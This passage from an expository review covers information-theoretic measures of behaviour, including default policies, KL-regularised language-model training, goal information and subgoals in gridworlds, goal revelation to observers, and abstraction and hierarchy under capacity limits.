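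The second part can hide large differences between tasks. In Polani's 11 × 11 grid, the best policy needs 0.17 bits per step if the goal is in the corner and 1.17 if it is in the centre. With a default that picks all four directions equally, the charge is 1.17 bits in both cases. When the goal is in the corner, 1 bit of this is for never going south or west, which requires no knowledge of position. Archer and colleagues criticise Rubin and colleagues' measure because, with a uniform default, the charge is no lower when the goal lies to the north or east of every state and half the actions are never useful.

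A badly chosen default also changes what the agent does. Suppose going left is worth 1 unit more than going right in every state. With a coin-toss default and β = ln 3, the best policy goes left only 75% of the time, however long the agent has been doing the task. Always going left would require no information about the state, but the charge still penalises it because it departs from the coin toss.

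Mutual-information regularisation deals with this by learning the default from the agent's average behaviour, much as the Blahut–Arimoto iteration does. If the agent replaces the default completely each time it improves its policy, the odds of going left triple every round, so it goes left 75% of the time, then 90%, then 96%. The charge eventually falls to zero. At that point D(p(a)‖ρ(a)) is also zero, so the charge equals the policy information.

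The method was meant to improve exploration as well as to measure information. Archer and colleagues explain that a high-entropy policy spreads its attempts equally over all actions, including useless ones, while a learned default concentrates them on actions that have proved useful. The agent begins with a low β so that it tries a wide range of policies before settling.

Even when the default policy is learned, we must still choose which states to average over. In Discounted Information, Larsson and colleagues fix a distribution over states and find the single distribution over actions that minimises the average charge. The table shows how these measures differ from the earlier ones.

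| Measure | What it compares the agent's behaviour with | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant information | Its own average behaviour, over a given distribution of states | One decision |
| Information-to-go | Its own average behaviour, with all states weighted equally | Every decision after the first, and the environment's responses |
| Control information | A fixed default, often uniform | Every decision on the route |
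| Discounted Information | The best default that ignores the state, for a fixed distribution of states | Every decision, with later ones counting for less |
| Mutual-information regularisation | A learned default, weighted by discounted visits | Every decision, with later ones counting for less |
| Decision Information | Its own average behaviour, over the states it visits before the goal | Every decision, all weighted equally |
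| Linearly solvable control | The system's passive dynamics | Every change to the probabilities of the next state |

Behaviour alone can't show which default is right because, as Levine points out, a non-uniform default can be absorbed into the reward. Imagine someone who turns left nine times in ten. Left and right may be equally good and the person may have a habit of turning left, in which case the control information is zero. Or the default may be a coin toss and left may be worth 2.2 units more, at β = 1, in which case the control information is 0.53 bits per turn. Both explanations predict the same behaviour, so a figure for control information depends on an assumption about what the agent would do without effort. The policy information is the same under both explanations, and it is zero if the person turns left just as often everywhere.

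### Language models

The most widely used default policies today are language models. A language model is trained first to predict text, and developers then often use reinforcement learning to make its replies more helpful or more accurate. The prompt x is the state and the reply y is the action. In a common version of this training, the developers maximise

average reward − (1/β) D(π(y|x)‖ρ(y|x)),

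where the default ρ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training. Papers on language models usually write β for the price of a nat, which is 1/β here.

The best policy has the familiar form π(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x) exp[βr(x,y)]. A model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the charge for a reply is the sum of the charges for its tokens. Each token is added to the end of the text, so the transitions are not random and the naive version of control as inference handles risk correctly. The transitions become random when the model uses a search engine or waits for a person to answer.

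The usual reason for the KL penalty is the same as in the robustness argument. The reward often comes from a second model trained to imitate human ratings, and its scores become unreliable for text unlike its training examples. Staying near the original model limits how far training can exploit the second model's errors. A few bits of divergence are enough for a noticeable change. If a developer generates 16 replies and keeps the highest-scoring one, the KL divergence of the resulting distribution from the original is at most ln 16 − 15/16 nats, or 2.6 bits for the whole reply.

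These bits don't measure how much of the prompt the model uses, because the default depends on the prompt as well. For a default of this kind, the identity becomes

average charge = I(S;A) − the average of log₂ [ρ(a|s)/p(a)].

The last term measures how much better the default predicts the model's actions than the model's own average over all prompts does. If the original model already translated French well and training did not change how it translates, the charge for a translation is zero, even though the reply depends on almost every word of the prompt. The charge can also be positive when an action carries no information about the prompt. Suppose the original model began one reply in eight with "Certainly", whatever the prompt, and the trained model begins every reply that way. The charge for the opening word is then 3 bits.

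Developers also drop or replace the default for reasons unrelated to what a model needs to know. DAPO, a recipe for training reasoning models that researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University published in 2025, leaves out the KL charge on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point anyway. ProRL, a method for longer training that Nvidia researchers published the same year, keeps the charge but periodically replaces the frozen copy with a recent version of the model. If the new copy is identical to the current model, the measured divergence drops to zero even though the model's behaviour has not changed.

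## Rooms and doorways: where an agent must consult its goal

An agent with only one goal never has to look it up, because one fixed policy serves that goal in every state. The information counted so far has therefore been about the world. Most people and animals have different goals at different times, and what they should do in a given place depends on their current goal. Van Dijk (2013), in *Informational Constraints and Organisation of Behaviour*, gives the example of walking into the kitchen, where he might make tea if he is thirsty or a sandwich if he is hungry.

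### Bits about the goal

Let G be the agent's current goal, and let π(a|s,g) be the probability that it takes action a in state s when its goal is g. The goal information is

I(A;G|S) = the average of log₂ [π(a|s,g)/π(a|s)].

Here π(a|s) is the average of π(a|s,g) over the goals the agent might have in that state. It is the best prediction someone could make of the agent's action if they knew where the agent is but not where it is going.

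Suppose a corridor leads to a junction, with one possible goal to the left and another to the right, each equally likely. In the corridor, the agent walks forward whichever goal it has, so both probabilities in the formula are 1 and the logarithm is 0 bits. At the junction, an agent with the left-hand goal goes left with probability 1, but π(left|s) is ½, so the logarithm is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. The same holds for the right-hand goal. If the corridor has nine cells, the agent makes ten decisions and uses an average of 0.1 bits per decision, but it uses the whole bit at the junction.

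If the goal is on the left nine times in ten, the average at the junction falls to 0.47 bits. Going left takes 0.15 bits and going right takes 3.3, because the right turn departs much further from what the agent usually does there.

If every journey begins in the corridor, the agent needs 0 bits again beyond the junction, because an agent in the left arm must have the left-hand goal. If some journeys begin in the left arm, some agents there have to turn round, and an agent needs goal information to know whether it is one of them. The number of bits needed in a state therefore depends on where journeys start as well as on the layout.

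The measure has to take the state as known. Suppose the agent reaches the junction from the south and the north equally often, and the goals lie to the east and west. An agent heading east turns right if it comes from the south and left if it comes from the north. The turn alone therefore reveals nothing about the goal, and I(A;G) is zero. The turn gives the full bit once we also know which direction the agent came from.

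In a building with many rooms, many policies may reach every goal by a shortest route, and some of them use more goal information than others. Van Dijk, Polani and Nehaniv (2010), in *What do You Want to do Today?*, defined the relevant goal information as the smallest I(A;G|S) with which an agent can reach a required level of performance. The method is the one for relevant information with the goal in place of the state, and the same argument gives the best policy:

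π(a|s,g) ∝ π(a|s) exp[βQ(s,g,a)],

where Q(s,g,a) is the value of action a for an agent with goal g. The algorithm updates the values for every goal, then the policy, then the average over goals in each state, and repeats until the numbers settle.

### Six rooms

Van Dijk and colleagues tried this on a grid of six rooms with doorways between them. The agent could move north, east, south or west, and all goal cells were equally likely. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 1, which lost 10% of its value for each step of delay. With half the goal information that the best policy needs, the agent achieved close to 90% of the best possible performance.

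In his thesis, van Dijk used a larger building from earlier work on subgoals by Özgür Şimşek and Andrew Barto. Naming the goal there takes 9.4 bits, enough to distinguish about 675 equally likely cells. An agent that always takes a shortest route needs only 1.06 bits of that information per decision on average, and with four moves to choose from, it could never use more than 2 bits. Van Dijk pictures a complete record of the goal in long-term memory and a small working memory that holds only the part the agent needs for its current decision.

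An agent needs a lot of information about its goal in the central parts of the building, where the goal could lie in any direction, and little in the outer parts. An agent next to a wall has fewer useful moves. In a doorway only two moves are useful, so the agent never needs more than 1 bit, which is often less than it needs in nearby cells.

The highest local values were at crossing points, which are cells in line with two doorways and sometimes several steps away from both. Suppose a room has a doorway in its north wall, above column 6, and another in its east wall, at row 6. An agent starts in column 1, row 1, near the south-west corner. Whichever doorway it needs, it has to go at least five cells east and five cells north, so it can make the ten moves to column 6, row 6 without consulting its goal. From there, one doorway is to the north and the other is to the east, so the agent has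 to choose between them.

An agent that minimises goal information therefore keeps its options open for as long as it can and tends to follow the same paths whatever its goal. In van Dijk's larger building, the agent spent much of its time on a lattice of cells in line with the doorways, which he called ritualised behaviour. A policy that chose evenly among all the best moves spread the agent more widely.

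Putting off a decision can be dangerous, as when a driver steers into a corner at the last moment. Van Dijk and colleagues reply that the reward should already include such risks, in which case the best policies avoid them. Whoever writes the reward function must therefore account for the risks, because a reward that counts only steps gives the agent no reason to decide early.

Goal information can also partly replace information about the world. In van Dijk's six-room grid, an agent with more precise information about its position could reach the same performance with less information about its goal, and vice versa. This trade-off existed only below optimal performance; to perform optimally, the agent needed a fixed amount of each, however the two were weighted.

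### New bits and old bits

The total number of bits an agent needs in a cell doesn't show whether it has just had to look something up. In a long hall with an exit at each end, suppose agents start anywhere and are equally likely to need either exit. An agent in the middle needs 1 bit to choose its direction, and it needs that same bit one step later.

Van Dijk and colleagues separate the two cases by taking the agent's past actions as known. The new goal information in state sₜ is

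I(G;Aₜ|A₀…Aₜ₋₁, sₜ).

In the hall, the agent uses 1 bit of new information about its goal at the first step and 0 bits at every later step, because the first step already depended on which exit it needed. Suppose instead that a building has two wings with two offices in each, and all four offices are equally likely goals. The agent needs 1 bit to choose the wing and 1 bit to choose the office, and each bit is new when the agent uses it.

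In the six-room grid, van Dijk and colleagues averaged the new information over sequences of up to five steps. Two of the cells that needed the most goal information had nearly the same total, but much more of it was new in the one in front of a doorway. New information was highest at doorways and corners.

Van Dijk and Polani (2011), in *Grounding subgoals in information transitions*, proposed that the places where an agent has to consider new goal information, which they called "transition states", are natural subgoals. A program can find these states automatically and use them to build options. An option is a ready-made policy for part of a task, such as "go to the north doorway", which an agent can select as if it were a single action. The method requires a set of tasks with different goals in the same environment, so that moves have the same results whatever the goal is.

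In his thesis, van Dijk added a measure of the old goal information that an agent can now forget:

I(G; past states and actions | Aₜ, sₜ).

This revealed two kinds of subgoal. At a doorway, both measures are high because the agent can forget which doorway it was looking for and now needs to know where in the new room its goal is. At a crossing point, the agent needs new information, but the amount it can forget does not peak there.

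Most earlier methods looked for bottlenecks, states that connect otherwise separate parts of an environment. Some counted how often an agent visited each state, and others analysed the graph of possible moves. These methods also find doorways, but they aren't designed to find crossing points, which are ordinary cells in the middle of a room. A crossing point is not a bottleneck, because every room would still be accessible if a pillar blocked it.

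The two approaches can also give different results for doorways. Suppose one doorway leads only to a storeroom that never contains a goal or a starting point. The doorway is a bottleneck in the graph, but no agent needs goal information to go through it.

Van Dijk and colleagues argue that methods based on bottlenecks build in the designer's assumptions about what makes a good subgoal, while theirs needs only the hypothesis that organisms use information economically. That seems too strong. Their subgoals also depend on how likely each goal is and on which actions the agent has. If the agent in the room with two doorways could also move diagonally, it could put off its decision beyond column 6, row 6. The method also has to work out good policies for all the goals before it can find any subgoals, whereas a graph method needs only a map. The subgoals may therefore help an agent more with later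 tasks in the same building than with the first ones. (InfoBot, the subject of a later section, estimates goal information while the agent is still learning.)

### Intermediate goals at no extra cost

Archer and colleagues looked for useful intermediate goals in open grids without any doorways. As the distance between two cells they used their combined cost of steps and Decision Information, the total departure of the agent's moves from its usual ones:

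F(s→g) = expected number of steps + (1/β) × Decision Information.

At high β, F is close to the ordinary distance. At low β, information makes up more of F, and the corners of the grid move closer together. F usually differs between a journey and its return, so Archer and colleagues averaged the two directions to draw a map. At β = 0.1, the map of an 11 × 11 grid looked like a net wrapped around a ball.

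If a shortest route from home to the station passes the post office, the part up to the post office is also a shortest route, so posting a letter on the way adds no distance. Mathematicians call shortest routes geodesics. Archer and colleagues define an infodesic as a sequence of places for which the values of F for the separate legs add up to the value of F for the whole journey. An agent following an infodesic can make each place on it an intermediate goal without raising the total F.

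Infodesics are rarer than geodesics. Many contain only the start and the goal, so Archer and colleagues also accepted sequences in which the two totals were nearly equal. The places in a sequence need not be next to each other. The agent moves partly at random, so it may miss an intermediate place unless it adopts that place as a goal. It can use a different policy for each leg.

For example, in a 7 × 7 grid with diagonal moves and β = 100, an agent can go from the top left corner to the top right in six steps, either straight along the wall or via the cell diagonally below the goal. The totals for the two routes differ by only 0.05%. The policy favours this cell because a diagonal move up and to the right suits most starting points. Over all journeys to that corner, the agent spends about a fifth of its time in this cell.

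When information is weighted more heavily, the best waypoint can be far from the direct route. At β = 0.07, Archer and colleagues considered a journey from the lower part of the grid to a cell just above and to the right of the centre. The direct route takes three steps. Going to the top right corner first takes at least seven, but it lowers the combined cost by about 19%. An agent needs little information to reach the corner, and from there the goal is straight down the diagonal. Corners were the most common intermediate places on infodesics, and cells on the edges and diagonals were considerably less common. These places act as pivots, where an agent switches from one simple policy to another.

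Mountaineers do something similar when looking for a hut by a fence in fog. They aim for a point on the fence that they know is east of the hut, then follow the fence west. They walk farther than if they went straight to the hut, but they can navigate much less precisely.

### Does the combined cost obey the triangle inequality?

A distance obeys the triangle inequality if going by way of another place is never shorter than going directly:

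F(s→g) ≤ F(s→m) + F(m→g).

Step counts obey the triangle inequality, because if a route via m were shorter, it would itself be the shortest route to g. The combined cost F doesn't obey it in general. The 19% saving is one counterexample, and Archer and colleagues give a more extreme one at β = 0.01.

The agent starts in the top left corner of the 7 × 7 grid, and its goal is the next cell to the right. Information use is now penalised so heavily that the agent has to behave in almost the same way everywhere. For this goal it mostly moves left or diagonally up and to the right, which works from most of the grid, but in the top left corner both moves run into a wall. The agent moves right only about 1.6% of the time, so it can expect to waste dozens of steps, and the cost of reaching the neighbouring cell is 73.9.

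Suppose the agent first uses a different policy to reach the cell diagonally below and to the right, then switches back. From there, its two usual moves take it to the goal in either order. This reduces the total cost by 85%, to 10.92.

Part of this saving arises because F omits the information an agent with two policies needs to choose between them. Archer and colleagues' agent has no memory, so it would have to check its current subgoal at every decision. Archer and colleagues conjecture that, with a suitable measure for these checks, the total for going directly would never exceed the total for the two legs and the checks, but they leave defining that measure to future work. A natural candidate is the goal information I(A;G|S), with the current subgoal as G.

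The agent doesn't need the checks if the two policies never apply in the same cell, because its position then determines which one to use. Archer and colleagues give a theorem showing that the triangle inequality can still hold in this case. But at low β, the agent wanders so much that the areas covered by different legs usually overlap.

### What an observer learns

Since mutual information is symmetric, I(A;G|S) is also the number of bits that an observer who knows the agent's position learns about its goal from one action. Van Dijk and colleagues point out that an agent that minimises goal information therefore conceals its goal. In the room with two doorways, someone watching the agent for ten moves learns nothing about which doorway it needs, and then learns 1 bit. This only delays the discovery, because the observer knows the goal once the agent stops there.

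If an observer sees every state and action, the total it learns about the goal over a route is the sum of the new goal information at each step. In the building with two wings, the total is 1 bit for the wing plus 1 bit for the office.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) studies an observer who sees only the states. In its setting, a person works with a robot that doesn't know the person's goal. The paper defines goal revelation as I(G;ξ|s), where ξ is the sequence of states over a fixed number of steps, starting from state s.

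An observer obviously can't learn more about the goal than there is to know, so goal revelation is at most H(G). But there is a tighter limit. Put two goals in the same class if the person would behave identically under both in every situation that could arise during those steps, and call the class Z. The goal determines Z, and it affects the states only through Z. Leaving out the starting state to keep the notation short, this gives

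H(G) = H(Z) + H(G|Z)
H(G|ξ) = H(Z|ξ) + H(G|Z).

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

I(G;ξ) = H(Z) − H(Z|ξ) ≤ H(Z).

The variety of behaviour therefore limits what an observer can learn about the goal, however many goals there are. Suppose a hundred offices are equally likely goals, with fifty behind each of two doors, and the observation ends at the doors. Identifying the office takes 6.6 bits, but the agent can behave in only two ways before the doors, so the observer learns at most 1 bit. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues disclose that Claude, Anthropic's language model, carried out the mathematical derivations in their preprint, for which they take full responsibility, and the derivation of this limit is short enough to check by hand.

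The two lines also separate two reasons why a goal can stay hidden. H(G|Z) is the uncertainty that remains because different goals lead to the same behaviour, and H(Z|ξ) is the uncertainty that remains because different behaviours can lead to the same states. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues measured both in 50,000 randomly generated one-step tasks with five goals and eight actions. Of the 2.32 bits needed to name the goal, the outcome revealed 0.50 on average. Random outcomes accounted for 1.69 of the missing bits and shared behaviour for only 0.14, although at least two goals shared a best action in a third of the tasks. Shared behaviour would matter far more in a building where moves always succeed and goals lie behind common doorways.

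Goal revelation doesn't measure success. Suppose a person has one of two equally likely goals and presses the matching button on a machine. The machine delivers what they want nine times in ten and otherwise fails in the same way for both goals. The outcome reveals 0.9 bits about the goal. If someone swaps the wires, the person never gets what they want, but the outcome still reveals 0.9 bits.

Success does guarantee, however, that the states reveal some information about the goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derive a lower bound from Fano's inequality, a standard result that relates the chance of guessing correctly to mutual information. If a person has one of two equally likely goals, no outcome satisfies both, and the person succeeds 90% of the time with either, then the states must reveal at least 0.53 bits about the goal.

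## Coarse states and layered decisions under an information limit

Under Walsh's rule for zero regret, an agent may merge only states that call for the same action. An agent with too few bits to follow this rule must also merge states that call for different actions, and find a response that is good enough for all of them. In *Bounded Rationality, Abstraction, and Hierarchical Decision-Making*, Genewein, Leibfried and colleagues (2015) explore the hypothesis that abstraction and hierarchy may both result from such limits, without a designer building them in.

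### Recommending a category

In one example, a recommender system suggests a product based on what a customer has already bought. There are 13 possible purchases, grouped into four categories and two super-categories. For someone who has bought a laptop, the best suggestion is a laptop sleeve, worth 3 units of reward. Suggesting the best-seller in the same category (computers) is worth 2.2, and the best-seller in the wider super-category (electric devices and electronics) 1.6.

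Leaving out one of the four baking purchases makes the groups equal in size, and a short calculation then solves the problem. Suppose the remaining 12 purchases are equally likely and a suggestion from the wrong group earns nothing. The best policy is the one with the highest average of ln Z(s), where Z(s) is the sum from the exponential formula for a single choice. If the system uses only one kind of suggestion, and uses each suggestion of that kind equally often, Z is the same for every purchase:

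super-category best-sellers: ½ [exp(1.6β) + 1]
category best-sellers: ¼ [exp(2.2β) + 3]
single items: (1/12) [exp(3β) + 11].

Mixing the kinds only gives a weighted average of these three numbers, so the best policy uses whichever kind has the largest Z. It uses super-categories up to β = 0.97, categories from 0.97 to 1.33, and single items above 1.33.

| β | Suggestions in use | Information | Average reward |
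|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 super-category best-sellers | 0.30 bits | 1.29 |
| 1.3 | 4 category best-sellers | 1.17 bits | 1.88 |
| 1.4 | 12 single items | 2.51 bits | 2.58 |

At β = 0.9, all six purchases in a super-category get the same response. At β = 1.3 the groups shrink to three purchases each, and at β = 1.4 every purchase gets its own response. The changes are abrupt, with policy information jumping from 1.20 to 2.34 bits at β = 1.33. Genewein and colleagues found similarly sharp transitions in the full version, and at β = 1.3 their system suggested category best-sellers for all but three of the 13 purchases.

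The system groups a laptop with a monitor because one suggestion suits both, not because they look alike. This grouping also depends on the list of actions. If the system could suggest only single items, each purchase would have its own mix of suggestions at every β above zero. The system would guess wrong more often as β fell, but no categories would form. The limit on bits therefore selects a level of abstraction from those that the designers' actions and rewards make available. Without actions that suit several purchases, the exponential formula guarantees only that states with the same reward for every action get the same policy, and that all states get the same policy when β is zero.

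### Percepts that suit the actions

Genewein and colleagues next put a limited sensor in front of the decision. The state S produces a percept X, and the agent chooses its action A from the percept alone. Each stage has its own price, and the aim is to maximise

average reward − (1/β₁) I(S;X) − (1/β₂) I(X;A).

The solution for the action stage is the usual exponential, with the reward averaged over the states that the percept leaves possible. For perception, it is

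p(x|s) ∝ p(x) exp[β₁ΔF(s,x)],

ΔF(s,x) = Σₐ p(a|x)Q(s,a) − (1/β₂) D(p(a|x)‖p(a)).

ΔF is the reward the agent can expect in state s if it perceives x, minus a penalty for choosing an action. A percept is therefore good if it leads to a good action with a small penalty, even if it gives a poor picture of the state. The later decision determines how bad each sensor error is, so nobody has to specify that separately.

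In their example, an animal meets others of nine different sizes. Three sizes are small prey, and each has its own best hunting method. Three are medium-sized prey, for which one general method works as well as any. The other three are predators, and the only sensible response is to flee. If the sizes are equally likely, identifying the exact size takes 3.17 bits. Identifying the exact size only for small prey, and otherwise just whether the animal is medium-sized prey or a predator, takes 2.11 bits and loses no reward.

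When both stages had plenty of capacity, the optimal sensor made these distinctions. Genewein and colleagues compared it with a hand-designed sensor that reports size with some random error. Both sensors carried about 2 bits, but the hand-designed one used some of them to tell predators apart, and the animal did worse with it.

They then increased the penalty on information in the action stage. This ruled out separate responses to small and medium-sized prey, so the optimal sensor stopped distinguishing them, even though the penalty on information in perception had not changed. In effect, the sensor now distinguished only predators from prey. With the hand-designed sensor, the animal earned about the same reward but used more bits.

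*An information-theoretic on-line update principle for perception-action coupling* (Peng, Genewein and colleagues, 2018) turned this into a method that learns from one trial at a time. The original algorithm must evaluate every action in every state in each round. In the online version, a small neural network produces the percept, the agent acts, and the program then adjusts both stages slightly to improve the trade-off. On the animal example, it reached the same trade-off as the original algorithm after roughly 50,000 trials.

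Peng and colleagues also tried it on a simulated Nao, a small humanoid robot, which saw one of four mugs in a 16 × 12 pixel camera image. The mugs had no handle, a handle on the left, a handle on the right, or handles on both sides. The robot could lift the mug with either hand or both, or leave it alone. Lifting a one-handled mug with both hands earned a slightly lower reward than using the correct hand.

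With high capacity, the robot learned the best action for each mug. With less capacity for action, it used both hands to lift every mug that had a handle, left the one without a handle alone, and perceived only whether a mug had a handle. Making that distinction takes at most 0.81 bits, compared with 2 bits for identifying the mug. With very little capacity in either stage, it always lifted with both hands and used no information.

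The result depended heavily on the learning rates, which Peng and colleagues chose by trying many values. The method may also stop at a solution that is only locally best. They acknowledge that nothing physical limited their robot to so few bits. They suggest that a bottleneck could help a robot generalise, but the experiment didn't test this.

### A general response and a refinement

A few bits are often enough to find a good general response, and a few more improve it. Genewein and colleagues describe an agent choosing among four ways to grasp a cup. Two grips avoid spilling, and one of those is slightly better. An agent that starts with no preference needs about 1 bit to earn 95% of the best possible reward, mostly by avoiding the two bad grips. It needs 2 bits to choose the best grip reliably.

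To divide such a decision between two levels, Genewein and colleagues let the agent first choose a general response X, which sets a default p(a|x) for the final action. A second level then looks at the state again and adjusts that default. The objective is

average reward − (1/β₁) I(S;X) − (1/β₃) I(S;A|X).

In their example, an automated test at a clinic gives a first diagnosis and a specialist refines it. The possible diseases are one heart disease and two lung diseases. Each disease has two types, and each of the six types has its own best treatment. If the types are equally likely, choosing the right treatment every time takes log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits.

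Suppose the clinic can buy cheap processing units that handle at most 1.58 bits each. A single unit can't choose among six treatments, but the decision can be split across two levels. The automated test uses log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits to identify the disease, and the specialist uses 1 bit to identify its type. The total is still 2.58 bits. Processing them costs 0.26 units of reward with the single-stage processor, which handles 10 bits per unit of reward, and 0.17 with the cheap units, which handle 15.

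When the budget is too small to identify every type, the best division of labour depends on how common each type is. If all types are equally common, the test should identify only the disease. The specialists then use their whole budget to distinguish the two types of heart disease, because general treatment works less well for heart disease than for lung disease. If heart disease is more common, the test should identify its two types and put all lung patients in one group. A specialist then works out which lung disease each of them has.

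The two levels don't follow from the charge for information alone, as the chain rule for mutual information shows:

I(S;X) + I(S;A|X) = I(S;X,A) ≥ I(S;A).

The left side is the total information that two levels need, and I(S;A) is what one level needs for the same behaviour. If the price per bit is the same everywhere, splitting a decision can never reduce the total price. In the clinic, splitting reduced the total because some units had a lower price per bit, and two levels were needed because each unit could handle only a limited amount of information.

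Genewein and colleagues found that both levels are useful only if the first needs fewer resources to process information than the second and also has limited capacity. When they raised the number of possible first diagnoses from three to six, the first level made the whole decision and the specialists added nothing. If the second level needs fewer resources, it should make the whole decision itself.

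Their algorithm doesn't always find this solution. When the second level carried only a slightly lower penalty, the algorithm sometimes converged to a solution that used both levels, although using one would have been better. There is no proof that it converges to the best solution for either two-stage arrangement, and the result can depend on the starting guess. A hierarchy that appears in a simulation may therefore result from how the algorithm searches, even when a hierarchy isn't the best solution.

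### Refining the description during learning

In these examples, the agent knows the reward for each action and makes one decision. In *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, Rosas (2026) extends the approach to tasks with many steps and asks how detailed an agent's description of its task should be at each stage of learning.

Rosas compresses actions as well as states. In walking, "advance the free leg" means moving the right leg if the left one is planted, and the left leg if the right one is. Merging states alone can't express this, because the two situations require different commands. Rosas therefore lets the abstract action ā depend on both the state and the action. The abstraction is soft, so a state can belong to several abstract states s̄ with different probabilities.

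The abstraction should distort the task as little as possible within two limits:

I(S̄;S) ≤ c₁ and I(Ā;S,A|S̄) ≤ c₂.

The first limits the bits kept about the state, and the second limits the further bits kept about the action and its context. To find solutions, Rosas minimises

I(S̄;S) + λ I(Ā;S,A|S̄) + β × (average distortion),

where λ is the price of an action bit relative to a state bit.

The distortion is a distance between state-action pairs. Two pairs are close if they give similar immediate rewards and lead to similar next states, where the same distance determines which states count as similar. In the experiments, the distance between (s,a) and (u,b) is

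d = |r(s,a) − r(u,b)| + γW,

where γ is the discount factor and W is the smallest average distance over which one would have to move probability to turn one distribution of next states into the other.

Rosas then bounds the error in the agent's estimate of how good each state is. Let V be the values that the agent has worked out using the abstraction, translated back to the original states, and let V* be the best possible values. In the worst state,

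error in V ≤ (learning error + abstraction error) / (1 − γ).

The learning error is how much one more Bellman update would change the values within the abstraction. The abstraction error measures how far a state can be from the states that share its code, after matching each action with its closest counterpart.

The proof starts with an ordinary Bellman update T, which leaves V* unchanged and shrinks the gap between any two sets of values by at least a factor of γ. Writing |·| for the largest difference in any state,

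|V − V*| ≤ |V − TV| + |TV − TV*| ≤ |V − TV| + γ|V − V*|,

so |V − V*| is at most |V − TV|/(1 − γ). The agent doesn't perform T itself, but a version that passes through the abstraction. The difference between V and TV is therefore at most the change that this version makes, which is the learning error, plus the gap between the two versions, which is at most the abstraction error.

The bound can help decide when to refine the abstraction. At γ = 0.95, it is 20 times the sum of the two errors. If the abstraction error is 0.1, reducing the learning error from 1 to 0.1 lowers the bound from 22 to 4, but eliminating the remaining learning error would lower it only to 2. Rosas's rule is to start with a coarse abstraction and move to a finer one, by raising β, once the learning error has fallen to the size of the abstraction error.

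Rosas tested the rule on three small standard tasks. In Four Rooms, an agent walks to a goal in one of four rooms. In Taxi, it collects a passenger and drives to a destination. In DoorKey, it must fetch a key and open a door to reach the goal. The table shows Rosas's results, converted into bits, at the first point where the agent's policy was optimal. The last two columns give the effective number of state-action pairs as a share of the original number.

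| Task | State bits kept | Action bits kept | Share of pairs, adaptive | Share of pairs, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Rooms | 7.26 of 8.70 | 1.79 of 2.00 | 32% | 95% |
| Taxi | 8.38 of 8.97 | 0.52 of 2.58 | 16% | 33% |
| DoorKey | 6.44 of 7.86 | 0.84 of 2.32 | 13% | 20% |

The exact method merges pairs only if they have the same consequences for the task, while the adaptive one can merge more because it allows errors in value that don't change the best policy. The division between states and actions also makes sense in Taxi, where an agent can ignore most differences between actions because picking up and dropping off a passenger matter only in a few situations.

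The compression is smaller when measured in bits than when measured by the number of effective pairs. The abstraction for Taxi has 16% as many effective pairs as the original task but keeps 77% of the bits. In Four Rooms, the abstraction keeps 7.26 bits about the state, although the agent can use at most 2 bits to choose among its four moves.

This gap comes from the distortion measure. In the five-cell corridor with the goal in the middle, an end cell and its neighbour call for the same move, but one is two steps from the goal and the other is one. This difference doesn't affect relevant information, but it does affect Rosas's distance because the two cells have different values. Rosas writes that the method quantifies how much state and action information a task contains, but this is true only for an agent that has to estimate values as well as act.

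In a fourth task, SysAdmin, an operator looks after a ring of two to seven computers and can reboot one at a time. Computers fail more often when their neighbours are down. As the ring grew, the abstraction needed a smaller share of the full information to reach 99% of the best performance. The abstract states carried an average of 1.20 bits about how often each pattern of three neighbouring computers occurred, and 0.97 bits about how many computers had failed.

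All of these experiments used λ = 1 and a simplified algorithm that compressed states and actions together. They therefore measured how the bits divided between states and actions, but they didn't test an agent with a separate limit for each. The program also had every reward and transition in advance and used them to compute the distances, so the results don't show that an agent could save effort this way in an unfamiliar task.

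The rule in the experiments also used the average distortion, while the bound requires the worst-case distortion. Rosas shows that the worst case can exceed the corresponding average by a factor as large as the number of states, which is 416 in Four Rooms. The runs support the rule as a useful heuristic, but the bound doesn't guarantee their results.

### Goals before states

Genewein and colleagues start with a detailed list of states and then remove detail, as does Rosas. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) object to this order in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*. The usual models describe the world as states and then use rewards to evaluate them, but Amir and colleagues argue that living agents have no such neutral description to begin with. Someone crossing a busy road attends to the crossing and the signal, while someone hailing a taxi on the same road attends to the types of vehicle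 and whether they are free.

They draw on Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of about the seventh century, who held that people group things under a concept because those things serve the same purpose. Someone who wants to drink counts various objects as cups because each can hold water, even if they have nothing else in common.

In Amir and colleagues' theory, an experience is a sequence of actions and observations. Each policy produces a probability distribution over experiences, and a goal is a ranking of these distributions. A telic state (from the Greek *telos*, end or purpose) is a set of distributions ranked as equally good. Suppose you want to walk to the park. If you only care about getting there, every route belongs to the same telic state. If you also want coffee on the way, the routes that pass a café form one state and the other routes form another.

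This explains why a new goal can change which distinctions an agent makes, but the explanation still relies on some descriptions that come before the goal. The theory takes the possible actions and observations as given, and Amir and colleagues assume that the agent already has a fixed model of how its surroundings respond. For example, a walker can't sort routes by whether they pass the café unless the café affects something the walker can observe.

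Starting with too much detail also does little harm to a count of bits. A coin on the floor of Four Rooms that lands at random at every step and affects nothing would double the number of states, but an abstraction that ignores it would keep as many bits as before. Only the percentage would change, from 32% to 16%, which is another reason to prefer bits. Leaving out something the agent's goal depends on is more serious, because no compression of the designer's list of states can restore it. Amir and colleagues' objection is strongest for experiments on people and animals, where the subject may not represent the task as the experimenter does.

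### Where the levels come from

In a hierarchy of descriptions, each coarse group splits into smaller ones, as electric devices split into computers and small appliances. The recommender's groups nest because the shop's categories do. Rosas's abstractions also range from coarse to fine, but they need not nest, so two states that share a code at a high resolution may have different codes at a lower one.

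Van Dijk and colleagues' subgoals also needed more than a limit on bits, because their method requires several possible goals in the same building.

The argument for levels is stronger if the agent has to search for its action. Genewein and colleagues describe an agent that draws candidate actions from its default policy and rejects them until one is acceptable. If its policy differs from the default by K bits, the agent needs at least 2ᴷ draws on average, so each further bit doubles this minimum. Finding the one right action among 64 equally likely candidates takes 6 bits and an average of 64 draws. If the agent can first find the right group of eight and then the right action within it, each search takes 3 bits and an average of 8 draws. The total is still 6 bits, but the average number of draws falls to 16. This works only if the agent already has useful groups and can recognise the right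 one without searching through its members.

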